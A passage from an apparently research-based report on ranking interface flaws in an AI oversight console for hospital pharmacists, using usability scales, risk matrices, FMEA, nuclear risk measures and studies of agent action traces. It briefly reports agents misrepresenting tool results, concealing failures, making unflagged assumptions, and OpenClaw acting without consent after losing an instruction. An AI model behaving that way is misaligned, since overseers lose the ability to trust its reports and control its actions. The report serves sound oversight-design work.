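Usability specialists often rate problems on a scale devised by the researcher Jakob Nielsen. A score of 0 means the rater doesn't consider something a usability problem, 1 is a cosmetic problem, 2 is minor, 3 is major, and 4 is a catastrophe that the developer must fix before release. Princeton University's *Heuristic Evaluation Handout* gives three factors to consider: how often the problem occurs, how hard it is for users to overcome, and whether it keeps bothering them once they know about it.

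These factors work well for a shopping website, where the usual harm from a bad interface is a frustrated customer. But none of them directly covers harm to a third party, such as a patient whose pharmacist misreads a screen.

Raters also disagree about severity. When 44 evaluators watched the same ten-minute recording of a usability test, agreement on severe ratings was only 57%. In a comparison described in a University of North Texas summary of usability research, results varied considerably even though every team used the same severity scale. The summary also reports Hertzum and Jacobsen's finding that evaluators tended to rate problems they had found themselves as more severe. Nielsen found no such bias, so it may depend on the method or the people. A hospital can easily guard against it by having people rate problems without knowing who found them.

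Using fewer levels may make them easier to tell apart. MeasuringU, a usability research company, began with a seven-level scale but found the middle levels hard to distinguish. It reduced the scale to four, still had trouble with the middle two, and settled on three. The NRC's manual also has three tiers, but raters still have to distinguish the top two, and the choice matters because a plant must correct a top-tier discrepancy but can argue for leaving a second-tier one uncorrected.

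Averaging several people's ratings reduces the effect of random disagreement. If the average correlation between two raters' scores is r, the average of k raters' scores has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Reliability is how closely that average would correlate with the average from another group of k similar raters. If r is 0.3, reliability is 0.3 for one rater, 0.63 for four, and 0.81 for ten. Most of the gain comes from the first few raters, so three or four are often enough.

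The formula assumes that raters make independent mistakes. Four developers who have never worked on a ward may agree closely because they all overlook the same danger. Averaging can also hide what one person knows. Suppose three developers rate the mismatched dates in D4 as 1, and a pharmacist rates them as 4 because she knows that an old kidney result can lead to a wrong dose. The average is 1.75, or roughly "minor". The majority rule in the turbine validation has the same weakness. It is better to ask the person with the unusual score why they chose it before calculating anything.

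### Ranking the hospital's four discrepancies

To use the NRC's tiers, the hospital has to replace the plant's safety margin with its own criterion. The top tier might contain discrepancies that could let a harmful dose into a patient's record without passing a dependable check. The second would contain those that could contribute to such a dose but leave another reasonable check in place, and the third those that only slow people down. The scores below are judgements that another rater could dispute.

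| Discrepancy | NRC tier | Nielsen's scale |
|---|---|---|
| D1: narrow screens cut off dose units | 1 | 2 |
| D2: the same mark means "high confidence" and "no data" | 2 alone, 1 with D4 | 3 |
| D3: "stopped" appears while changes continue | 1 | 3 |
| D4: two panes use different date formats | 2 alone, 1 with D2 | 1 |

D1 has the largest effect on the order. With the morphine solution, a pharmacist who reads the cut-off unit as milligrams could approve twice the right dose without noticing the error. A usability specialist might still reasonably call D1 minor, because it appears only in narrow windows and a pharmacist who notices it can widen the window.

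D2 has a higher usability score than D1 because the mark appears often and nothing on the screen shows its second meaning. D2 is in a lower tier because the pharmacist can still notice from the date of the latest blood test that the AI had no recent kidney result. A stricter hospital might still put D2 in the top tier, since some pharmacists will miss the date.

D3 ranks high on both scales. Its false message is a major usability problem but perhaps not a catastrophe, because people seldom press Stop and can learn to wait. Under the NRC's approach, it belongs in the top tier because wrong doses may continue to reach patients' records after the pharmacist has moved on to something else. The 1980s rule about past errors would probably apply too, since seven orders in the hospital's logs changed after a stop command.

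On its own, D4 belongs in the second tier because a pharmacist may take an old blood test for a recent one, though the same discrepancy would be cosmetic in a calendar app. When the hospital considers D2 and D4 together, both move up to the top tier, because D4 weakens the check that made D2 tolerable. If a developer repairs the dates, D2 can return to the second tier, so the hospital needs to rank the remaining discrepancies again after each repair.

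### When everything is in the top tier

All four discrepancies have now reached the top tier, so the hospital can no longer use the ranking to decide where to begin. This is a common complaint about ranking by consequence alone, because someone with enough imagination can think of a way for almost any flaw to cause a death. An article in MedTech Intelligence gives the example of a needlestick, which is usually a small injury but could transmit HIV. The problem could be worse for a general-purpose AI agent with access to someone's email, files and bank account, because nearly every part of its interface has some connection to a serious loss.

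The FDA faced a version of this objection. Its draft guidance of December 2022 would have required the application for any new device with a critical task to include a full human-factors report with validation tests. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, writes that the draft appeared to increase the number of applications that would need such data. In the final version, issued in May 2026, the FDA added a step in which a manufacturer whose device has critical tasks also considers how people have used similar interfaces, how complex the interface is, and whether existing safeguards are adequate.

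FDA staff gave examples at a public meeting, according to the transcript of FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). A new single-use lancet for drawing blood has critical tasks, but it is simple and resembles devices already on the market, so the manufacturer can explain why it isn't submitting test data. An implanted drug pump needs a new validation test if its programming screen changes to a touchscreen, because its interface is complex and has a history of use errors.

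This change concerns what manufacturers send to the FDA. It doesn't allow them to ignore critical tasks, and FDA staff agreed at the meeting that an application's category doesn't lower the standard for testing. Lenz also expects disputes over how to weigh the three considerations, and thinks more devices may need validation tests anyway.

The hospital could similarly leave all four discrepancies in the top tier and use other evidence to order them. D3 should come first because it has already let unwanted changes through. D1 and D4 could follow quickly if D1 needs only a wider column and D4 only a common date format. Fixing D4 would also make D2 less urgent. To keep remote possibilities out of the top tier, the hospital could ask for a written sequence of events for single discrepancies as well as for combinations, including the checks that would have to fail.

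Ranking by likelihood as well might still leave too many entries in one tier, even if it isn't the top one. In the turbine validation, 30 of the 36 entries had priority 2, so the plant still had to decide where to start.

The objection is strongest where an organisation has good evidence about likelihood and ignores it. The FDA's reason for putting severity first is weaker for software that keeps logs. The hospital can count how many times a week the green mark appears without data behind it, a kind of count few infusion pump manufacturers could make in 2016. But it can't count how often the mark misleads a pharmacist, because the log of a mistaken approval looks the same as the log of a careful one. The hospital can use the count to rank two equally dangerous flaws, but a low count is a poor reason to move either out of the top tier.

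## Ranking discrepancies by calculated risk

A hospital with four discrepancies in its top tier might try to rank them by estimating how likely each one is to hurt somebody. Engineers in other industries do this with a matrix of severity and probability, a product of three scores, or a mathematical model of possible accidents. People who apply these methods to AI mostly carry them over unchanged. The methods depend on knowing how often operators err, and AI deployers usually don't have that information.

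### The severity and probability matrix

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out how military projects assess hazards. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists an amended edition as current, but the table below follows the 2012 text. An assessor first chooses a severity. A catastrophic mishap could kill or permanently disable someone, or cost at least $10 million, while a negligible one costs less than $100,000 and no working days. The assessor then chooses a probability and looks up the risk:

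| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Calculated risk uses the probability of the mishap, which may be much lower than that of the flaw. D1 cuts off a dose unit whenever the window is narrow, but a patient dies only if the pharmacist misreads the unit, the wrong dose looks believable and nobody on the ward catches it. An assessor might therefore rate D1 as catastrophic but remote, and D2, the ambiguous green mark, as critical and occasional. Both would be Serious risks. D3, the false "stopped" message, might be catastrophic but improbable because people seldom press Stop, and D4, the mismatched dates, might be frequent but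 negligible. Both would be Medium risks, so the matrix gives the hospital no reason to repair D3 before D4.

The rating also depends on how many copies of the system the assessor considers. Suppose D1 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a patient at any one hospital in a year. If the developer sells the console to 1,000 hospitals, the chance of at least one death is almost 10% a year. The standard describes each probability level separately for a single item and for a whole fleet, so a hospital and the developer could reasonably rate the same flaw differently.

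Each cell covers a wide range of risks. Slides from the defence-industry association NDIA reproduce example figures from an earlier edition, in which "remote" covers probabilities from one in a thousand down to one in a million. Two hazards in the same cell could therefore differ in probability by a factor of nearly 1,000.

A matrix can reverse the order of two risks. With those figures, a 2 in a million chance of losing $10 million is catastrophic and remote, so it is rated Serious. A 9 in 1,000 chance of losing $900,000 is marginal and occasional, so it is rated only Medium. But the expected loss is $20 for the first risk and $8,100 for the second, about 400 times as much. People may reasonably give extra weight to catastrophes, but few would give this one enough to rank it higher.

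Tony Cox, the best-known critic of these matrices, examined their mathematics in a 2008 paper. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) summarises its main objections. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (less than 10%, in Cox's example). If severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common, decisions made with a matrix can be worse than random.

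For example, suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, with "high" starting at 0.5, and the two values for each hazard add up to 0.75. A hazard with probability 0.65 and severity 0.1 is high on one scale, so it gets a medium rating, but its risk is only 0.065. Another with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 is low on both, so it gets a low rating, but its risk is 0.14. The same reversal occurs for every pair of these hazards with different ratings, so choosing between them at random would be more accurate. More severe interface discrepancies could easily be less probable too, since designers tend to put more safeguards around dangerous actions.

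Cox's estimates of how often matrices go wrong don't predict the error rate for a particular register. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), part of his proof assumes that probability and severity are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, which is true of few real sets of hazards. But errors are more common when severe hazards tend to be rare, so relaxing the assumption doesn't necessarily make the matrix more accurate.

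Julian Talbot defends matrices as a quick way to get results from a workshop and present them clearly, though he concedes that inexperienced or biased people can produce misleading ratings. In his reply to Cox, he also criticises the paper's example definitions of consequence and likelihood. Better definitions would help assessors agree on a cell, but that cell would still contain very different risks.

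The Department of Defense supplements this matrix for software because the chance that a particular software function will fail is hard to determine, and past records are a poor guide. Assessors combine severity with the amount of control the software has, from category 1 (autonomous) to category 5 (no effect on safety). The result determines how much analysis and testing the software needs, and the department states that it isn't a measure of risk.

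This approach would treat D3 more seriously. An assessor who believed the console had several independent safeguards, including Stop, might put it in category 3. Learning that people can't trust Stop would be a good reason to move the console to category 2. Since a wrong dose can kill, the console would then need the most thorough checking, including an analysis of the code.

### The risk priority number

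The US military introduced failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949. Engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail, with the causes and effects of each failure, and usually sort the list by a risk priority number. They calculate this number by scoring severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the scores (Perreault, Gallegos and colleagues, 2024, *Usability Challenges of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) within the V-Model*). A high detection score means people are unlikely to notice the failure in time.

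Medical-device manufacturers also use FMEA for use errors. The scores below are illustrative. The last two columns show the results when the hospital treats the same scores differently.

| | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number | With severity 9 relabelled as 20 | Sum of original scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: cut-off units | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 | 320 | 19 |
| D2: ambiguous mark | 7 | 4 | 7 | 196 | 196 | 18 |
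| D3: false "stopped" | 9 | 1 | 9 | 81 | 180 | 19 |
| D4: mixed date formats | 3 | 9 | 3 | 81 | 81 | 15 |

D2 comes first, and the false "stopped" message ties with a date-format nuisance.

The tie means little because the scores are ordinal. A severity of 9 is worse than a 7, but the scale doesn't specify how much worse. If the hospital relabelled its 9 as 20, the order of severity would stay the same, but D1 would overtake D2, and D3's number would be more than twice D4's.

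Adding the scores can make more sense than multiplying them. Suppose each extra point on any of the three scales stands for a threefold increase in the underlying quantity. The scores then act as exponents, so multiplying the quantities corresponds to adding the scores. Ranked by sum, D1 and D3 would tie for first, and D4 would be well behind. Frequency scales often work roughly this way, but severity scales may not, so the sum isn't a dependable replacement for the product.

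Perreault and colleagues similarly warn that risk priority numbers only sort the list, and that the gap between two numbers doesn't show how much more important one problem is. Changing a single score can also change the order. D3 has an occurrence score of 1 because few sessions involve the Stop button, but the false message appears every time someone presses it during a batch. A rater who scored occurrence on that basis would give D3 a 10, and its number would rise from 81 to 810. If a pharmacist persuaded the team to raise D4's severity from 3 to 9, D4's number would be 243, putting it ahead of D1 and D2.

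Complaints about FMEA scoring are decades old. Perreault and colleagues describe a 1991 study of analyses by nine suppliers. All of them had at least some of seven deficiencies, such as "reckless and improper" classification of severity. The military standard in the suppliers' contracts already gave guidance on all seven. A 2017 review of 220 papers and 109 patents also recorded complaints that results were subjective and hard to repeat.

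Perreault and colleagues still want to keep the method, partly because people in the field recognise its value for finding use errors. They attribute many of the complaints to timing, because engineers have to do the analysis early in a project, before detailed design and tests provide much of the information it requires. They suggest first deciding which parts of a new design would benefit most from the analysis. This is a good defence of listing failures and their effects, but it doesn't clarify what the product of the scores means.

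Multiplication does make sense with real quantities. Suppose pharmacists press Stop during a batch 20 times a year, with two wrong doses still waiting each time. If 90% of those doses get through because the pharmacist believes the message and leaves, that makes 36 wrong doses a year. Suppose also that D4 produces 2,000 ambiguous dates a year. If pharmacists misread 5% of them and 1% of the misreadings lead to a wrong dose, that makes one wrong dose a year. The hospital can count the Stop presses and the ambiguous dates in its logs, but the other factors include the chance that a person makes a mistake, which is much harder to measure.

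### Importance measures for human actions

Nuclear plants use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the sequences of events that could lead to an accident. Each sequence begins with an event such as a loss of power and continues through failures of equipment and people until the reactor core is damaged. Analysts calculate the frequency of each sequence by multiplying the frequency of the starting event by the probabilities of the failures that follow, then add up the frequencies of all the sequences.

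Consider an action that an operator fails to perform with probability p. Some accident sequences include this failure and others don't, so the plant's total risk is

R = a + bp

where a is the risk from sequences that don't involve the action, and b is how often the plant reaches a state in which only this action can prevent damage. Suppose a is 6×10⁻⁵ a year, b is 4×10⁻³ a year (about once in 250 years) and p is 0.01. Then bp is 4×10⁻⁵, and R is 10⁻⁴ a year, or one damaged core in 10,000 years.

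The NRC's *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (2007), also called NUREG-1764, uses two measures of an action's importance:

- Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the total risk that comes from sequences in which the operator fails. Here it is bp/R, or 0.4.
- Risk achievement worth is how many times greater the risk would be if the operator always failed. Here it is (a + b)/R, or 40.6.

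A discrepancy that raises p from 0.01 to 0.05 adds 1.6×10⁻⁴ to the risk, which multiplies R by 2.6. In general, a discrepancy that multiplies p by k multiplies the total risk by 1 + F(k − 1), where F is the Fussell-Vesely importance. The same fivefold increase in errors on an action with an importance of 0.01 would raise the total risk by only 4%. Calculated risk has a large advantage over the risk priority number because it has a definite meaning and takes account of what the display is for.

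NRC reviewers use these measures to decide how closely to examine a change in what operators do. They use each measure, together with the plant's overall risk, to assign the action to one of three levels of human-factors review, then apply the stricter result. For risk achievement worth, the boundaries between levels correspond roughly to 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ damaged cores a year. If the operator in the example always failed, the figure would be about 4×10⁻³ a year, so the action would get the most detailed review.

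Reviewers can then move the action up or down a level for reasons the model may not capture. For example, they ask whether people have taken over a job that used to be automatic, whether the display has changed significantly, and whether someone less qualified now does the work. Using these measures to rank discrepancies would extend the NRC's method, because somebody also has to estimate how much each discrepancy raises p.

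A wrong estimate of p affects the two measures in opposite directions:

| p | Total risk per year | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.4×10⁻⁵ | 0.06 | 63 |
| 0.01 | 1.0×10⁻⁴ | 0.40 | 41 |
| 0.05 | 2.6×10⁻⁴ | 0.77 | 16 |

The NRC considers this a strength of using both measures, because an error in p that makes an action look less important on one makes it look more important on the other. The risk if the operator always fails, a + b, doesn't depend on p, so an organisation can estimate it without knowing how often its operators err.

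The NRC also has methods for assessing changes that have no risk calculation. An analyst can ask which safety function would be lost if the operator failed, what else could still perform it, and which accidents would become more likely. If no risk analyst is available, reviewers can consult a list of actions that are important at most plants. But the NRC cautions that a new action may be highly significant even though no earlier assessment includes it. Approving an AI agent's work will often be a new action.

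A risk model can include only the accidents that its authors thought of. If they overlooked pharmacists who correct orders by hand during a batch, they will underestimate the importance of Stop, even if their arithmetic is correct.

### How analysts estimate p

Human reliability analysis is the usual way to estimate p. An analyst divides the task into steps, such as noticing a wrong dose and rejecting it, and considers how each could go wrong. The analyst then takes an error rate for similar tasks from records, simulator trials or expert judgement, and adjusts it for conditions such as time pressure, training and the quality of the display. If pharmacists miss 1% of wrong doses on a clear screen, and the analyst judges that a display that cuts off the unit makes a miss five times as likely, p becomes 0.05. This estimate depends heavily on the factor of five, which may be little more than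 an educated guess.

The analyst also has to consider whether someone else would catch the mistake. If two pharmacists each miss 5% of wrong doses independently, 0.25% get past both. But if the second reads the same narrow screen and repeats the first one's mistake half the time, 2.5% get through, ten times as many. The NRC therefore expects reviewers to assess dependent actions together.

*InSight-R* (2025) proposes a framework for nuclear operations that combines structured knowledge with data on operators' behaviour to identify errors caused by the interface. Such data would also be valuable for AI oversight, but three problems make p harder to estimate there.

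One problem is the shortage of data. A perfect result from 15 participants rules out only values of p above 0.18, at 95% confidence. In the nuclear example, R could then be anywhere between 6×10⁻⁵ and 7.8×10⁻⁴, a thirteenfold range. Showing that p is below 0.01 with the same confidence would take about 300 trials with no misses.

The developer may replace the model before anyone has completed 300 trials. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, lists changes in a model's effectiveness over time among the main challenges. It also states that researchers don't yet understand under what conditions oversight works.

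The hardest problem is that people's errors depend on the AI's errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes an experiment in which participants classified patterns of dark and light cells with help from a simulated AI. On patterns the AI got wrong, participants who had its help made errors 32% to 35% of the time, compared with 4% for people working alone. A human error rate measured without the AI would have been far too low. The standard deviations were nearly 40 percentage points, so people varied widely in how often they followed the bad advice.

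Radiologists showed a similar effect in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The system was simulated, and the researchers had made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, so these figures don't transfer directly to a real clinic.

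The effect was much smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a study of people interpreting radiographs. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, although students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points. Participants answered before they saw the AI's feedback, which may have made them harder to mislead. Because results vary this much, a hospital can't simply take a value of p from a published experiment.

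This dependence also complicates the formula. In the hospital, b includes how often the AI proposes a dangerous dose, and p is the chance that the pharmacist misses it. An update that halves the AI's errors can increase the risk if it more than doubles p. Suppose dangerous proposals fall from 2% to 1% while pharmacists, who now see fewer mistakes, miss 30% of them instead of 10%. The share of proposals that are dangerous and get through rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. The analyst therefore has to estimate both b and p again after the update.

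### Early attempts with AI systems

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) extends the nuclear approach to AI with methods for sampling possible hazards, tracing the paths by which they could cause harm, and handling uncertainty. It includes a workbook that guides assessors in applying these methods and recording their reasoning. Recording the reasoning makes an assessment easier to challenge, but assessors still need evidence about how operators behave.

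*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes the most concrete trial. They adapted FMEA and the four severity levels of MIL-STD-882E to sort problems in an AI system that checks financial documents for auditors. They ran the system 220 times on 120 sets of invented documents, 100 of which also had a version with a planted error. Their monitors produced 10,453 findings. The software sent the 243 findings in the second-highest severity level to people and left the rest to automatic tracking.

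Of those 243 findings, 220 came from a quirk of the test, in which the software counted hidden Mac files as missing documents, so the saving is less impressive than it looks. The monitors also couldn't distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones, because other faults in the system hid the planted errors. Since each monitor came with a suggested severity, the trial mainly shows that severity labels can shorten a reading list, not that the right findings reached people.

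Boston and colleagues had planned to rank discrepancies by probability and exposure (how widely a failure spreads) as well as severity. They used severity alone because a single simulated system couldn't provide data on probability or exposure. An AI developer with real users could supply some of that data, but many developers will lack it when a product is new.

*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews attempts to use language models to list possible failures, causes and effects. The models speed up the writing and can suggest failures that engineers overlooked. They could also do some of the scoring, but their severity, occurrence and detection scores are inconsistent and need human checking. Using a model would produce the scores faster, but the measure calculated from them would still be poor.

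### Choosing a method

The matrix is best for initial sorting and for deciding who must approve a risk. In US military projects, a user representative must formally agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. A hospital could similarly require its chief pharmacist to approve any decision to leave a Serious discrepancy uncorrected. The matrix is too coarse to rank repairs within a level, and software also requires the assessment of how much control the system has.

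FMEA is a good way to make a team think through each failure, particularly whether anyone would notice it in time. The team should keep the three scores separate and sort by severity, then use detection to break ties. With the illustrative scores, the order is D3, D1, D2 and D4. This order still depends on the raters' judgement, but a frequent minor failure can't rank above a rare severe one.

Importance measures are the best of these methods for deciding which operator tasks deserve the most attention, but a full calculation suits only organisations with a good risk model and credible data on human error. Other organisations can set p to 1 and estimate the harm if the operator missed every error. Suppose the hospital's AI proposes 100,000 changes a year, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and other checks would stop 80% of those. If pharmacists approved everything, 20 dangerous doses a year would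 get through. The hospital can estimate most of these numbers from automated tests and its own records. It can then compare the result with the same figure for other tasks before it spends money measuring how often pharmacists err.

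## What an oversight display should show

An oversight display is the screens and signals an operator uses to follow an AI system and decide whether to intervene. After a hospital identifies which of its pharmacists' tasks could do the most harm, it still has to decide what the display for those tasks should show. Nuclear guidance covers the contents of such displays in some detail. For AI agents, the evidence comes from a few small experiments, and their results are less encouraging than a designer might hope.

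### Five things an operator needs to know

An operator needs to know what the system is doing, what it is trying to achieve and on what assumptions, what it will do next, how reliable it is on this kind of case, and whether a control has taken effect. On the pharmacist's console, that might look like this:

| What the operator needs to know | What the console could show |
|---|---|
| Current state | 18 of this batch's 40 changes are in patients' records |
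| Goal and assumptions | Lower doses for weak kidneys, assuming the blood test of 3 April still holds |
| Next action | Halve Mr Hall's morphine dose |
| Reliability on similar cases | Pharmacists found errors in 6 of the last 200 proposals of this type |
| Effect of a control | Stop received, 3 changes still to come |

The situation awareness-based transparency model covers everything in this table except the Stop command. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed it in 2014 for people who supervise robots and other automated agents. Its three levels cover the agent's current actions and goals, its reasoning, and its predictions and their uncertainty. Because the levels describe the agent, no level is specifically for the effect of the operator's commands.

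The automation section of the NRC's NUREG-0700 has a similar list, with goals, processes, progress and reliability. It also covers feedback from controls and who is responsible for what. Under "operation by consent", automation acts when an operator directs it to, while under "operation by exception" it carries on alone unless it meets particular circumstances. Summer Yue thought OpenClaw was working by consent. After compaction removed her instruction, it acted without her consent, and apparently nothing on her screen showed the change.

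In the NRC's example of operation by consent, automation starts up a reactor in separate sequences and stops after each one so that the operator can verify the result and authorise the next. An AI agent's plan is a less reliable guide to what comes next, because the agent may change it when it meets an obstacle. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A display should at least mark where the current plan differs from the one the operator last saw.

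The reliability figure also needs care. Six errors in 200 proposals is 3%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%. The count includes only errors that somebody found, and it goes out of date when the model is updated. Even so, the figure is more useful than a general notice that AI can make mistakes, because that notice applies equally to every proposal on the screen.

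### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, and interpret, disregard, override or reverse the system's outputs. The article also calls for a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Like the other high-risk requirements, it takes effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

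Article 14 sets out what a person must be able to do and leaves the design of the screen to the provider. This is sensible for a law that covers everything from recruitment software to lifts, but it leaves gaps. For example, the article doesn't specifically require the display to confirm that a halt has happened. A regulator could still argue that the console in D3 doesn't comply, because nobody can oversee a system effectively while its display falsely reads "stopped". That argument is stronger than the provider's possible defence that pressing Stop does eventually halt the batch.

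The duty on automation bias is the hardest to turn into a design. A provider can add a sentence warning pharmacists not to rely too heavily on the AI, but the warning may not change what they approve. The provider has to test the display to find out whether it makes people more or less critical.

### When the display itself is wrong

A display can show all the right items and still mislead people when something behind it fails. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* reviews the evidence on such failures in nuclear plants and other industries. It came out in December 2025, but its first draft dates from 2010, and its guidelines have been part of NUREG-0700 since July 2020. The guidelines were written for nuclear plants, so applying them to AI systems is an extrapolation.

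One of its examples, a simple water tank, helps explain why these failures are hard to notice. Suppose the tank has sensors for the water level and the flow out, and the display calculates the flow in:

flow in = flow out + rate at which the stored water increases

A tank's level is steady if 10 litres a minute enter and leave. If a faulty level sensor then drifts upward as though the tank were gaining 2 litres a minute, a display that calculates the flow in from the level will show a rising level and a flow in of 12 litres a minute. Both readings are wrong but consistent, so the operator has no reason to doubt either. A separate sensor for the flow in would still read 10. The operator would then see the level rising with equal flows, which is impossible, and would suspect the level sensor.

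Reising and Sanderson tested this effect with 44 students who ran a simulated pasteuriser. Half used a graphical display that drew the relationships between readings, and half used a conventional diagram. Within each half, some had a full set of sensors and others a minimal set, with the missing values calculated. The students had to diagnose faults that could lie in either the process or a sensor. The graphical display gave the best results with the full set and the worst with the minimal set. In every condition except the best one, students diagnosed fewer than half the faults correctly.

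An oversight display should check an AI agent's summary of its work against a source other than the agent's own account. If the software writes the summary from the agent's log, the summary will repeat any false entry in the log. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which agents misrepresented the results of the tools they used or wrote reports that concealed failures. A pharmacist's console, for instance, could read the new dose from the patient's record instead of relying on the AI's statement that it changed the dose.

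The NRC's guidelines therefore call for a display that lets operators distinguish between information that a person entered, information that a sensor measured, values that software derived from other measurements, and higher-level summaries that software computed. An agent's prose doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, so an AI display probably needs a separate label for what the agent reports. The guidelines also call for an indication of whether data are valid, invalid or unvalidated. D2, the green mark that means both "high confidence" and "no data", breaks this rule.

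Professional operators notice many instrument failures. In a study at Norway's Halden Reactor Project, two crews dealt with simulated accidents while some readings were missing or wrong. They detected the problem in most scenarios, usually because someone pointed out a suspect reading to the whole crew, who then checked it against others. Sometimes they opened a valve and saw that a reading didn't change as it should. They said they trusted displays with wrong information less than displays with missing information. A pharmacist working alone has no crew to consult, and may have no other readings to check against if every item on the screen comes from the same AI.

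Frozen displays are a separate danger. The NRC describes a chemical plant where an overloaded control system stopped updating its screens. Operators who didn't know this kept moving valves while they waited for the display to respond. The valves ended up fully open or fully closed, which made the upset worse and led to an emergency shutdown. At a nuclear plant, an alarm system locked up and the crew didn't notice for over an hour. One simple remedy the NRC suggests is an on-screen clock, which shows whether the computer is still updating the display. An AI agent's display could show the time of the agent's last confirmed action, since a crashed agent may look the same as one that is thinking.

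Delays also make controls harder to use. An operator who sees no response to a command tends to repeat it, and both commands then take effect. For a stop control, the display needs to show whether the software has only received the command or the system has halted. If OpenClaw had replied to Yue's message with "added to the current run, which is continuing", she might have run to her computer two minutes sooner.

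The NRC acknowledges that most of the experiments behind this guidance used students and greatly simplified systems, so the size of the effects could be quite different for trained operators. But the tank example still applies to them, because even an expert can't spot a contradiction that the display doesn't show.

### Three studies of an agent's action trace

An action trace is the record of an AI agent's steps that a reviewer sees, often with the agent's reasoning, summaries and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors with such a trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web and writes code under a person's supervision.

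In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and reviewed its work with the existing display. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve calculations of whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed the log.

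The aquarium task was harder to check because the agent filled gaps without drawing attention to them. In six attempts it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. The NRC warns of a similar problem in nuclear plants, where automation can compensate for a failing component and hide the failure until compensation is no longer possible.

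For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A written account linked its statements to screenshots. A "specification" listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions. Participants then judged finished answers, two thirds of which were wrong.

| Summary | Wrong answers identified | Right answers identified | Average time |
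|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Written account | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

Participants who missed errors often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, most often with the flowchart. They caught more errors with the specification, which lists requirements instead of showing the process, but each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. Participants also spent over two minutes longer with the specification and went back to the full trace more often, because they found the specification hard to follow without the process. They may have caught more errors simply because they did more checking.

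The third study was better controlled. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the existing trace and four with a new display, in balanced order. Half the answers were wrong. The new display put the specification beside the trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if its status was unknown.

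Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data, with a correction for small samples. A value of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Participants caught errors faster with the new display (g = −0.65), but the gain in speed over all the answers was small (−0.29). Accuracy barely changed (0.18). With the new display, participants who missed an error were considerably more confident in their mistake (0.85).

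It is possible to work out the underlying counts from the published averages, and they make the picture clearer:

| | Existing trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

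Participants caught the same number of errors with each display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new one only because people accepted two correct answers that they had rejected with the old trace.

The change in confidence matters more. With the old trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than people who accepted a right one, but this difference disappeared with the new display. That doubt is valuable because it can lead somebody to ask a colleague or look again.

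These results are far from certain. The 95% confidence intervals run from about zero to 1.9 for the effect on confidence and from −1.5 to 0.1 for the effect on the time taken to catch an error. The time comparison also covers only the errors that people caught, which may not have been equally difficult with both displays. Participants could use a web browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference in accuracy. Still, the study establishes that faster review and greater confidence are poor evidence of better oversight.

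### Why active reviewers still miss defects

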